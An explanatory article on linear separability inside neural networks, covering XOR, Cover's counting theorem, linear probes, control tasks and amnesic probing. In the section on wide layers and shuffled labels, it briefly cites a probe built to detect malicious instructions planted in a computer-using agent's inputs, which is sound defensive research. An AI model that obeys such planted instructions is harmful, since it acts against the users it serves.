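# Linear separability inside neural networks, studied with probes and critical neurons

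## What does it mean for a layer to make classes linearly separable?

Two classes of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) divides them without error. This matters because a neural network that classifies inputs usually ends in a step that can draw only flat boundaries, so it makes mistakes if the classes are not linearly separable by then. Researchers therefore want to know at what depth the classes become separable and which parts of the network the separation depends on. They usually find the depth by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values, and look for the parts by identifying "critical neurons", the few components that a given prediction depends on.

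### Neurons, layers and points

A neuron, or unit, multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f to the sum z = w·x + b. The result, f(z), is the neuron's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5, where the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) produces z = 0.87. The simplest common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. With ReLU, this neuron's activation is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, z would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

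A layer is a group of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. For one input, a layer of d neurons produces a list of d activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. The list is also a point in d-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron. If a thousand images are fed through the network, each layer produces a thousand points, each with the label of its image.

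A hyperplane is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, for weights w that are not all zero. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and an 83-dimensional flat surface in 84. The hyperplane divides the space into a side where w·x + b is positive and a side where it is negative. A neuron computes w·x + b before applying f, so the last neuron of a two-class network classifies a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. Jurafsky and Martin therefore describe a classifier with one hidden layer as ordinary logistic regression, a linear method, applied to features that the network has learned.

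### Two classes, and several

Two sets of points A and B are linearly separable if some vector w and number b make w·x + b positive for every point of A and negative for every point of B. Cover (1964) used essentially this definition in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report for the US Air Force.

Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common, so we can test separability without searching for w and b. The convex hull of a finite set is the smallest convex region that contains it. In the plane, this is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A hyperplane that separates the sets also separates their hulls, because every point of a hull is a weighted average of the original points, and a weighted average of points on one side of a hyperplane stays on that side. Conversely,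 if the hulls are disjoint, we can find the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and the hyperplane halfway between them and perpendicular to the segment joining them separates the sets.

With more than two classes, linear separability can mean two different things, which *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) calls strong and weak separability. Classes are strongly separable if, for each class, there is a hyperplane with that class on one side and all the others on the other. They are weakly separable if each class c can be given a linear score w_c·x + b_c such that every point's own class scores highest. Strong separability implies weak, because the hyperplanes give scores that are positive for a point's own class and negative for the others. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) notes that the converse fails. For example, if classes A, B and C are at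 −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the scores −x, ½ and x rank the right class first at each point, but no single cut separates B from the other two because it lies between them.

The weak notion is the one that fits a network's readout, which picks the class with the highest score. Only the differences between scores affect this choice, so, as *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) points out, subtracting the first class's weights from every class's weights changes no prediction. With two classes, only one difference remains, and the condition reduces to the single hyperplane of the original definition.

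Every version of the definition depends on the labels. To say that a layer separates the classes is to make a claim about certain inputs, the points to which the layer maps them, and a particular labelling of those points, not about the layer alone. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a square and each has its own class. A line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the four classes are linearly separable even in the strong sense. If diagonally opposite corners are then merged into one class, no line can separate the two resulting classes, even though the points haven't moved.

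A layer can also make coarse classes separable without separating the finer classes inside them. Suppose a layer of one neuron places images of the digits 2, 4, 2, 4 at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and images of 1, 3, 1, 3 at positions 5, 6, 7, 8. A cut at 4.5 separates even from odd, but no single cut separates the 2s from the 4s or the 1s from the 3s. So separability for the labels on which a network was trained, such as even and odd, does not determine whether finer labels inside them are separable, and separability for the finer labels does not guarantee it for the coarse ones.

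### XOR with two hidden neurons

The diagonal labelling of the square is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron, an early type of artificial neuron, cannot compute it. A separating boundary would need b < 0 at (0,0) and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 at (1,1), which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. It would also need w₁ + b > 0 at (1,0) and w₂ + b > 0 at (0,1), which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the convex hulls of the two classes are the square's diagonals, which cross at (½, ½), so no line can separate them.

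A hidden layer of two ReLU neurons is enough to remove the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin present a solution that goes back to the deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2·h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before ReLU | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output h₁ − 2·h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
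| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the hidden layer, the line h₁ − 2·h₂ = ½ separates the two positive cases from the two negative ones. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the layer merges the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) into the single point (1,0), which makes the separation easy. The separation also depends on ReLU. The two inputs have already merged in the sums before ReLU, but the classes are still inseparable there because the points (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1) lie on one straight line with the positive case in the middle. ReLU moves (0,−1) up to (0,0), so the three points no longer lie on one line and a straight line can separate the classes.

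### Why the gain comes from the activation function

What happens in XOR holds generally. Before its activation function, a layer computes an affine map: it multiplies the incoming point x by a matrix M and adds a constant vector c. Suppose that a hyperplane with weights v and offset b separates the classes after this step. Its value at a transformed point is

v·(Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀv)·x + (v·c + b),

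where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The right-hand side is a linear score of the original x, with weights Mᵀv and a new offset. Hence the original points were already separable, by that very boundary. No affine map can create separability, whatever its weights.

An affine map can, however, destroy linear separability. Suppose one class contains (0,0) and (2,0), the other contains (1,1), and the map drops the second coordinate. A horizontal line separates the classes before the map, but afterwards the second class lies at 1, between the first class's points at 0 and 2, so the classes are no longer linearly separable. To rule out such losses, the map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different points to the same place. If its matrix M is injective, every weight vector w on the original space equals Mᵀv for some v, so every old boundary has an exact counterpart after the map. The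 affine step of a layer with fewer neurons than inputs cannot be injective on the whole input space, so it may lose separability that the previous layer had.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a somewhat stronger result. Their graded measure, which also covers classes that are not fully separable, keeps the same value under an injective affine map. They also checked the correspondence in a vision transformer, a type of image-processing network, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They took boundaries found at one end of an affine step, used the formula above to carry them to the other end, and compared which images fell on each side of the boundary. Of 7.2 billion comparisons, 84 came out differently. The theorem needs no experiment, so this mainly tests finite-precision arithmetic, but it also confirms that the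 affine steps in a real trained network can satisfy the theorem's condition.

Any gain in separability within such a layer must then come from the activation function, the only part that is not affine. The activation function can also destroy separability. For example, the points −1 and −2 on a line are separable if their labels differ, but ReLU maps both to 0, and no later layer can separate them.

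In the same transformer, Wei and colleagues counted the classes for which they could find an exact boundary against all the rest. In the first feedforward block (a pair of ordinary layers inside the transformer), after full training, they found one for 7 of the 200 classes before the activation function, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and for 177 after it. From the third block on, the count was 177 both before and after the activation function, as expected, since earlier activation functions had already made classes separable. The search can miss a boundary that exists, so the counts are minimums. With random weights, before any training, the count in the first block already rose from 0 to about 65 on average. A jump in separability across an activation function therefore does not prove that the network has learned anything.

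### Some of the neurons, or all of them

Researchers often study only some of a layer's neurons. If the classes are separable on those neurons, they are separable on the whole layer, because the same weights, with 0 for every other neuron, give the same scores. This argument also holds for several classes with a score each. The result also follows from the fact that no affine map creates separability, since dropping neurons is an affine map.

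The reverse is false. In the XOR network, h₁ and h₂ together separate the classes, but neither neuron does so alone. The value of h₁ is 1 for the positive cases, which lies between its values of 0 and 2 for the negative cases. The value of h₂ is 0 for both positive cases and also for the negative case (0,0).

This makes any comparison between a whole layer and a part of it lopsided. On a fixed set of points the whole layer can never do worse, so its success is no surprise if some small group of its neurons already succeeds. Success on the small group is the more informative finding. (New images are another matter. A classifier fitted to the whole layer has more weights to adjust to accidents of its training images, and it may well do worse on images it was not fitted to.)

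### How much separability comes free

The more neurons a layer has, the easier separation becomes, and beyond a certain size it is automatic. Cover worked out how the number of separable labellings depends on the number of points and dimensions. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in the plane: no three on a line). There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane can realise is

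L(N, d) = 2·Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is 0 when k exceeds n. For the four corners of a square this gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16, and the two missing labellings are XOR and its mirror image with the labels swapped.

The proof, set out briefly in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the points one at a time. Suppose a labelling of the first N points is separable. If some hyperplane that separates them passes through the new point, a tiny shift one way or the other puts that point in either class, so the old labelling gives two separable labellings. If none does, the new point's side is forced and the old labelling gives only one. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so L(N, d−1) of the old labellings give two new ones. Hence L(N+1,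 d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, yields the sum. Cover and Orhan both state the count for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops one term earlier. As Cover notes, an offset acts like one extra coordinate that always equals 1, and this adds the last term.

Dividing by 2^N turns the formula into something familiar. The share of labellings that are separable equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. This share is exactly one half when N = 2(d + 1), which is why Cover speaks of a capacity of two points per adjustable weight. A layer of 84 neurons offers a hyperplane 85 adjustable numbers, the offset included, and the halfway mark falls at 170 points:

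| Points in general position, 84 neurons | Share of all labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| up to 85 | all |
| 140 | over 99% |
| 170 | exactly half |
| 200 | under 2% |
| 1,000 | less than one in 10^170 |

If even and odd digits are separable on such a layer for thousands of images, chance cannot explain it. With real labels, images of one class tend to lie near each other. This grouping, which Cover explicitly left out of his analysis, lets the classes remain separable far beyond 170 points.

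A convolutional layer in an image network might output a grid of 28 × 28 positions with 256 activations at each, which makes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 dimensions. Any labelling of up to 200,705 points in general position is linearly separable there, and half of all labellings are still separable at 401,410 points. A few thousand images are far below either figure. Linear algebra shows the same thing without Cover's theorem. Requiring w·x + b to equal +1 for some images and −1 for the others gives a few thousand linear equations in 200,705 unknowns, and these have a solution for every choice of signs as long as the equations are independent. Real activations do not always meet that condition (two images with identical activations and different labels would violate it), but it is a mild one with so many dimensions. When it holds, a hyperplane can perfectly separate the images even if their labels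 are random. A researcher can therefore learn nothing about the network from the fact that a layer of this size perfectly separates the images used to fit the boundary.

Cover called a new point ambiguous when two hyperplanes both separate the fitted points correctly but put the new one on opposite sides. In the large layer, every further image in general position is ambiguous, because the labelling stays separable whichever label the image gets. In the small layer, at 170 points, the formula gives a new point about an 88% probability of being ambiguous if every separable labelling is equally likely. This ambiguity is the basic reason for judging a fitted boundary on fresh images.

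### Why look at the layers in between

The readout directly constrains only the last hidden layer, so ordinary training does not directly require an earlier layer to keep the classes on opposite sides of a hyperplane. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023), in *Hidden Classification Layers*, describe the usual expectation that each layer makes the data "somewhat more linearly separable" than the one before. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the linear probe under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that separability rose with depth, and attributed this to the fact that only the last layer has to make the classes separable. Later layers cannot add information about the label, because everything they compute is a function of the input. They can only rearrange that information or lose some of it. The intermediate layers do this rearranging,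 and the network's final answers do not show how. Two networks can give the same answer for every image but separate the classes at different depths, with different neurons, and with different groupings inside each class.

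## What does a linear probe measure, and what did the first probes find?

A researcher can find where in a network the classes become separable by attaching a copy of the network's final step to every earlier layer. Each copy, called a linear probe, learns to predict the labels while the network itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to find out whether a network makes its classes separable suddenly or gradually.

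### Fitting a probe

The probe computes softmax(W·h + b), where h is the layer's list of activations, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one offset per class. W·h + b gives each class a linear score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest score gets the highest probability, so softmax leaves the boundaries between classes flat.

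Fitting the probe requires the probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the training images, where p is the probability the probe gives to the right class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41, for an image of the first class and about 2.41 for an image of the third class.

A network learns by backpropagation, which sends an error signal from the output back through the layers to adjust their weights. Alain and Bengio block the probe's error signal where the probe joins the network, so that it changes only W and b. Without the block, training the probe would also change the network, and the probe would measure a different network from the one under study.

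Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Two researchers who fit a probe to the same activations until it converges will reach the same loss, wherever they start. Training a whole network doesn't guarantee this. When people suggested probes with several layers to Alain and Bengio, they thought the idea premature and listed as a drawback that fitting such probes would no longer be convex.

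The probe's loss is convex, but it has no minimum when the classes are perfectly separable, because doubling the weights of a separating probe always lowers the loss further. Alain and Bengio trained either to convergence or until the error on a separate validation set stopped improving. They judged the probe by its error on images it had not been fitted to, because a probe on a large layer can separate the images it was fitted to whatever their labels.

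### Cutting down large layers

The size of a probe can become a practical problem. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, has some layers with 200,704 activations. Researchers usually train it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A probe needs one weight per activation for each class, so a probe on one such layer would need about 200 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the whole of ResNet-50.

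Alain and Bengio list three ways of cutting such a layer down:

- Keep a random subset of the activations, always the same ones. They did this for Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier.
- Learn a projection to fewer dimensions. The drawback is that the projection matrix can take up more storage than the probe.
- Pool each channel into one number. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, and a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. Averaging over each of the 256 grids would leave 256 numbers out of 200,704. They used pooling for ResNet-50.

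Selecting, projecting and averaging are all affine maps, so they cannot create separability on a given set of images. If a probe separates the classes in the reduced layer, they were therefore separable in the full layer too, but a probe may fail because the reduction removed that separability. The reduction also discards more from some layers than from others. In Inception v3, each probe received 1,000 activations, which was a quarter of the activations in some layers but less than one in 400 of the 426,320 in the largest. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that they had no simple fair solution, though 13 of their 17 probes were at places with more than 100,000 activations, which made most of the comparisons less uneven.

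### Error falls with depth, mostly

Alain and Bengio's smallest real case was a network for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and they placed a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Even with random weights, before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Like the gain in Wei and colleagues' untrained transformer, this improvement didn't come from training the network, so researchers need to compare a probe's error with the error on an untrained copy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method in language research, describes several later studies that use randomised networks as a baseline for this reason.

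After ten passes through the training images, the probes' error fell at every step except the affine step of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. The drop at the convolutions is surprising because a convolution without its activation function is an affine map, so the best possible probe after it can be no better than the best possible probe before it. The convolutions must have made a good boundary easier for training to find from a limited number of images. A probe's test error therefore depends on both whether a good flat boundary exists and how easily the fitting procedure finds it.

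On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio measured an error of 0.99 at the input and 0.31 after the last block of layers. (Guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.999.) The error fell at almost every block in between and rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Part of the fall may come from the pooling. The first blocks of ResNet-50 have 256 channels and the last have 2,048, so the late probes received eight times as many numbers as the early ones.

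Inception v3 showed a similar pattern after two weeks of training, with probe performance improving almost perfectly steadily from layer to layer. This network has an auxiliary head, a second classifier that branches off partway through and contributes to training. The probes confirmed that the head performed slightly better than the main output early in training.

Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability "increases monotonically" with depth, but their measurements support only "almost monotonically". Their only explanation for this pattern was that the readout needs the last layer's features to be linearly separable, and they thought the pattern deserved a deeper investigation.

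Researchers had fitted linear classifiers to successive layers before the word "probe" came into use. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus fitted linear support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points) to the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, using labelled photographs from two other collections. On Caltech-101, accuracy rose from 44.8% at layer 1 to 86.2% at layer 5, and was 85.5% at layer 7. On Caltech-256, it rose throughout, from 24.6% to 71.7%. So the features the network had learned for one set of classes also made other classes easier to separate, although the last layers improved accuracy only on Caltech-256.

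*From Pixels to Sentiment* (2016), a study of networks that predict the emotional tone of an image, reports a clearer exception. Linear classifiers did worse on the fifth convolutional layer, and on the pooling step after it, than on the fourth, but they did better on the later fully connected layers than on the fourth. A layer can apparently make the classes less separable and still produce features that later layers use, since training optimizes only the final output.

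Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, had looked for the same trend with a more elaborate method. They measured the similarity between each pair of points in a layer with a Gaussian kernel, which gives higher values to closer points. From these similarities they extracted the d directions of greatest variation (kernel principal components) and fitted a linear model to them. They considered a layer good if the error was low even for small d. The model is linear in the components, but its boundaries can be curved in the space of activations, so this was not strictly a test of linear separability.

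They applied it to three kinds of network: an ordinary fully connected one, one first trained to model the images without labels, and a convolutional one. They trained each on 10,000 images of either digits or objects such as cats and trucks. In all three, the deeper layers allowed simpler and more accurate models of the task. On the digits, much of this improvement came in the first layers of the ordinary network, but in the last layers of the other two.

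Montavon and colleagues then trained the networks only to tell whether an image was upside down, and measured how useful each layer was for classifying the original ten classes. The ordinary network's layers were no more useful than its input. In the other two networks, the first layers still made the ten classes easier to model. How a network organised classes it was not trained to distinguish therefore depended on its architecture and its earlier training.

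All these results come from image classifiers from 2016 or earlier, which are small by today's standards, and later work has qualified the finding of a monotonic rise.

### Finding layers that do nothing

Alain and Bengio also wanted to show that probes can reveal faults that do not appear in the training loss. They built a network to classify MNIST digits that was far deeper than the task required, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 neurons each. In their trials, ordinary training had begun to break down at a depth of 64, so they tried two remedies.

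In one version they added a linear classifier at every 16th layer and included its errors in the loss. Unlike probes, these classifiers sent error signals back into the network, which then trained successfully. Probes at every layer showed the improvement spreading from the input towards the output, with each layer's error falling only after the previous layer's for most of the training.

In the other version, they added a skip connection that delivered the raw image directly to layer 64, along with the output of layer 63. They expected the second half of the network to learn first and wanted to see whether the first half would then become useful too. The network did become trainable, and judging by the loss alone, the fix would have looked successful. But the probes showed that layers 1 to 63 contributed nothing useful even after long training. A glance at the weights would not have exposed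 the problem, because the weights in those layers were not zero.

A high probe error shows only that no linear classifier could identify the digit well from those layers' outputs. To test directly whether the network ignores those layers, one could replace the output of layer 63 with a constant and check whether the answers change. Still, the probes correctly identified which layers to examine, and they took little effort to use.

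### More usable, but not more informative

If later layers cannot add information about the label, how can probe error fall with depth?

The data processing inequality implies that no layer contains more information about the label than the layers it is computed from. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label Y once the activations A are known. If a later layer B is computed from A, someone who knows A learns nothing more from B, so H(Y|A) = H(Y|A, B). Removing A cannot reduce the uncertainty, so H(Y|A, B) ≤ H(Y|B). Hence H(Y|A) ≤ H(Y|B), and the same holds at every further layer. In this sense, no layer is more informative than the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture.

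Their answer is to measure something else, namely how suitable a layer is for immediate use by a linear classifier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, later gave this idea a general form. Choose a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log p that any of them can reach when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest they can reach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

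I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is Shannon's mutual information, to which the data processing inequality applies. If V contains only classifiers of the form softmax(W·h + b), then H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy of the best linear probe.

The XOR network from the previous section makes a small worked example. Suppose its four inputs are equally likely.

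| Quantity | At the input | At the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about which input it was | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the label that a linear probe can use | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The hidden layer maps two of the inputs to the same point, which loses half a bit of information about the input but none about the label. A linear probe on the input can do no better than guess, giving each label a probability of one half every time. The classes are linearly separable at the hidden layer, so a probe there can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

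Linear separability can also decrease with depth. In a toy experiment, Alain and Bengio drew random points in 128 dimensions and labelled them by which side of a random hyperplane they fell on, so the classes were linearly separable at the input. They passed the points through 32 untrained layers of 128 neurons and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The probe error rose from essentially zero at the input towards 0.50, which is chance level. The layers can have lost hardly any information, because a random square matrix is almost certainly invertible and the activation function only halved negative values, which can be undone. Apart from rounding, every point could be recovered exactly from the last layer, even though a linear classifier could no longer separate the classes there.

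This is consistent with the MNIST result, where random layers helped. The MNIST network was shallow and a linear classifier on the raw pixels had room to improve, whereas the toy data were already perfectly separable, so their separability could only get worse.

Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data processing inequality because computation can create it, for example by decrypting a message. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, there is no violation because a feature only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information.

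What counts as usable depends on the predictor, and a probe's result also depends on the label the researcher chooses. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the labels of the network's own task, but a probe can be trained on other labels. Belinkov gives the example of probing a sentiment classifier for parts of speech, and traces such probing in language research back to 2015 studies of word representations. For large language models, *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical setup as a probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple property such as the number of lines in a piece of code. One of the main objections Belinkov reviews is that a probe may find a property the network never needed.

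## When does a probe's reading mislead?

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed along the network. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has weights of its own that are trained to predict the label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

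### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that produces a list of activations for each word of a sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from these activations, choosing among 45 tags. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag, even if the layer represents nothing about grammar.

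Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of the real task's 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. These assignments have no linguistic meaning, so the network can't have learned them. The probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

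| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the meaningless ones, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. But even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the meaningless tags right, so choosing it doesn't rule out memorisation.

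Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On accuracy alone, the second layer looks hardly better than an untrained version of the network, where the probe reached 96.3% but had a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has learned about grammar.

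Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. We therefore can't read selectivity as the share of the score that comes from the layer. They also argue for using the most powerful probe available when measuring how much information a layer holds. That seems right for Shannon information, but linear separability is about whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, so testing for it requires a linear probe.

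*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy. Thousands of arbitrary tags therefore take many bits to transmit, even if the probe memorises them perfectly.

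Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for labels that belong to whole sentences. Researchers can sometimes adapt the idea by asking which shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. For the control, the labels are shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

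### Wide layers and shuffled labels

By Cover's theorem, a probe's perfect score on the points it was fitted to can be strong evidence if the layer has few neurons, but it is worthless if the layer has more neurons than there are points.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a probe can fit its training examples perfectly even when their labels have been shuffled. The probe received 107,520 activations and was trained to detect malicious instructions planted in what a computer-using AI agent sees. With shuffled training labels, it reached an AUC of 1.000 on the training examples but only 0.492 on fresh examples with their real labels. With real training labels, it reached 0.998 on fresh examples.

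Other studies report only the score on held-out examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task, and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) first reduces each layer to 128 dimensions, and reports scores of about 0.48 with random labels and at least 0.99 with the real labels at the best layer.

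These results are weaker evidence than they look. If each example gets its own random label, a probe can't learn a pattern that applies to new examples, so its accuracy on them should fall to chance however wide the layer is. The check can expose a mistake such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets, but it can't show that a probe trained on meaningful labels avoids shortcuts. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because each word keeps the same random tag, so memorising the tags still helps on new sentences.

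Even when probes are tested on new examples, layers of different widths aren't fully comparable. A probe on a wider layer has more weights, which may make it less accurate on new examples, but it also has more directions to choose from, which may help it. The amount of data used to train the probes can also affect a comparison. Hewitt and Liang cite work from 2018 in which probes on trained and untrained networks were almost equally accurate, but with a smaller training set, the probes on trained networks were clearly more accurate.

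Besides reducing the layers to the same number of dimensions, researchers can use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the probe's loss. They can use validation data to choose the penalty's strength separately for each layer, and check whether the result depends on that strength. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, the AUC on fresh examples stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 when the strength changed 100,000-fold.

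### Readable but not used

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is positive for even digits and negative for odd ones, and the second is positive when the handwriting slants to the right. A probe can detect the slant perfectly, but if the readout gives the second neuron a weight of 0, changing that neuron will not change the network's answer.

Trained networks, too, can contain information that is useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property, such as the tense of a sentence, had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, yet probes could predict it about as well as in networks that needed it. This was true even when the networks learned their word representations from scratch, so pretrained representations don't fully explain the result.

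Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. For each property, they fitted a linear classifier to predict it from BERT's last layer, then projected the activations onto the subspace that the classifier doesn't use. They repeated both steps until no new linear classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

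Any large change to the activations might lower BERT's accuracy, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
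| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, where always guessing the most common answer would give 59%. Yet BERT's accuracy rose slightly when this information was removed. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the last layer's 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 would ruin BERT's accuracy.

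The phrase result is not clear-cut. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where it ends lowered accuracy to 56.2%. These losses are small, but larger than those from removing random directions. Removing the same information from middle layers also had some effect, so BERT may use it earlier and only carry it to the end. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only what linear classifiers can find, so the network may still have the property in another form, and that it may also remove other properties correlated with the target.

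Intervening on a model's activations sometimes shows that the model uses what a probe has found. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on examples that test whether verbs agree with their subjects.

A probe can also detect a property that the network uses but pick the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes that predict a number by ordinary least squares, without regularisation. If a layer is described by uncorrelated directions, each direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, but doesn't use another with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely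 along the unused direction. Ridge regression, a form of regularisation, adds a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

In the experiments, the unregularised probes predicted the target well, but interventions along their directions did not have the expected effect. In a toy transformer this happened even when the data included every possible input, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. Ridge probes largely avoided the problem when the penalty was chosen by the effect of interventions, so regularisation affects more than overfitting.

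A low score can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

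### Equal accuracy, different arrangement

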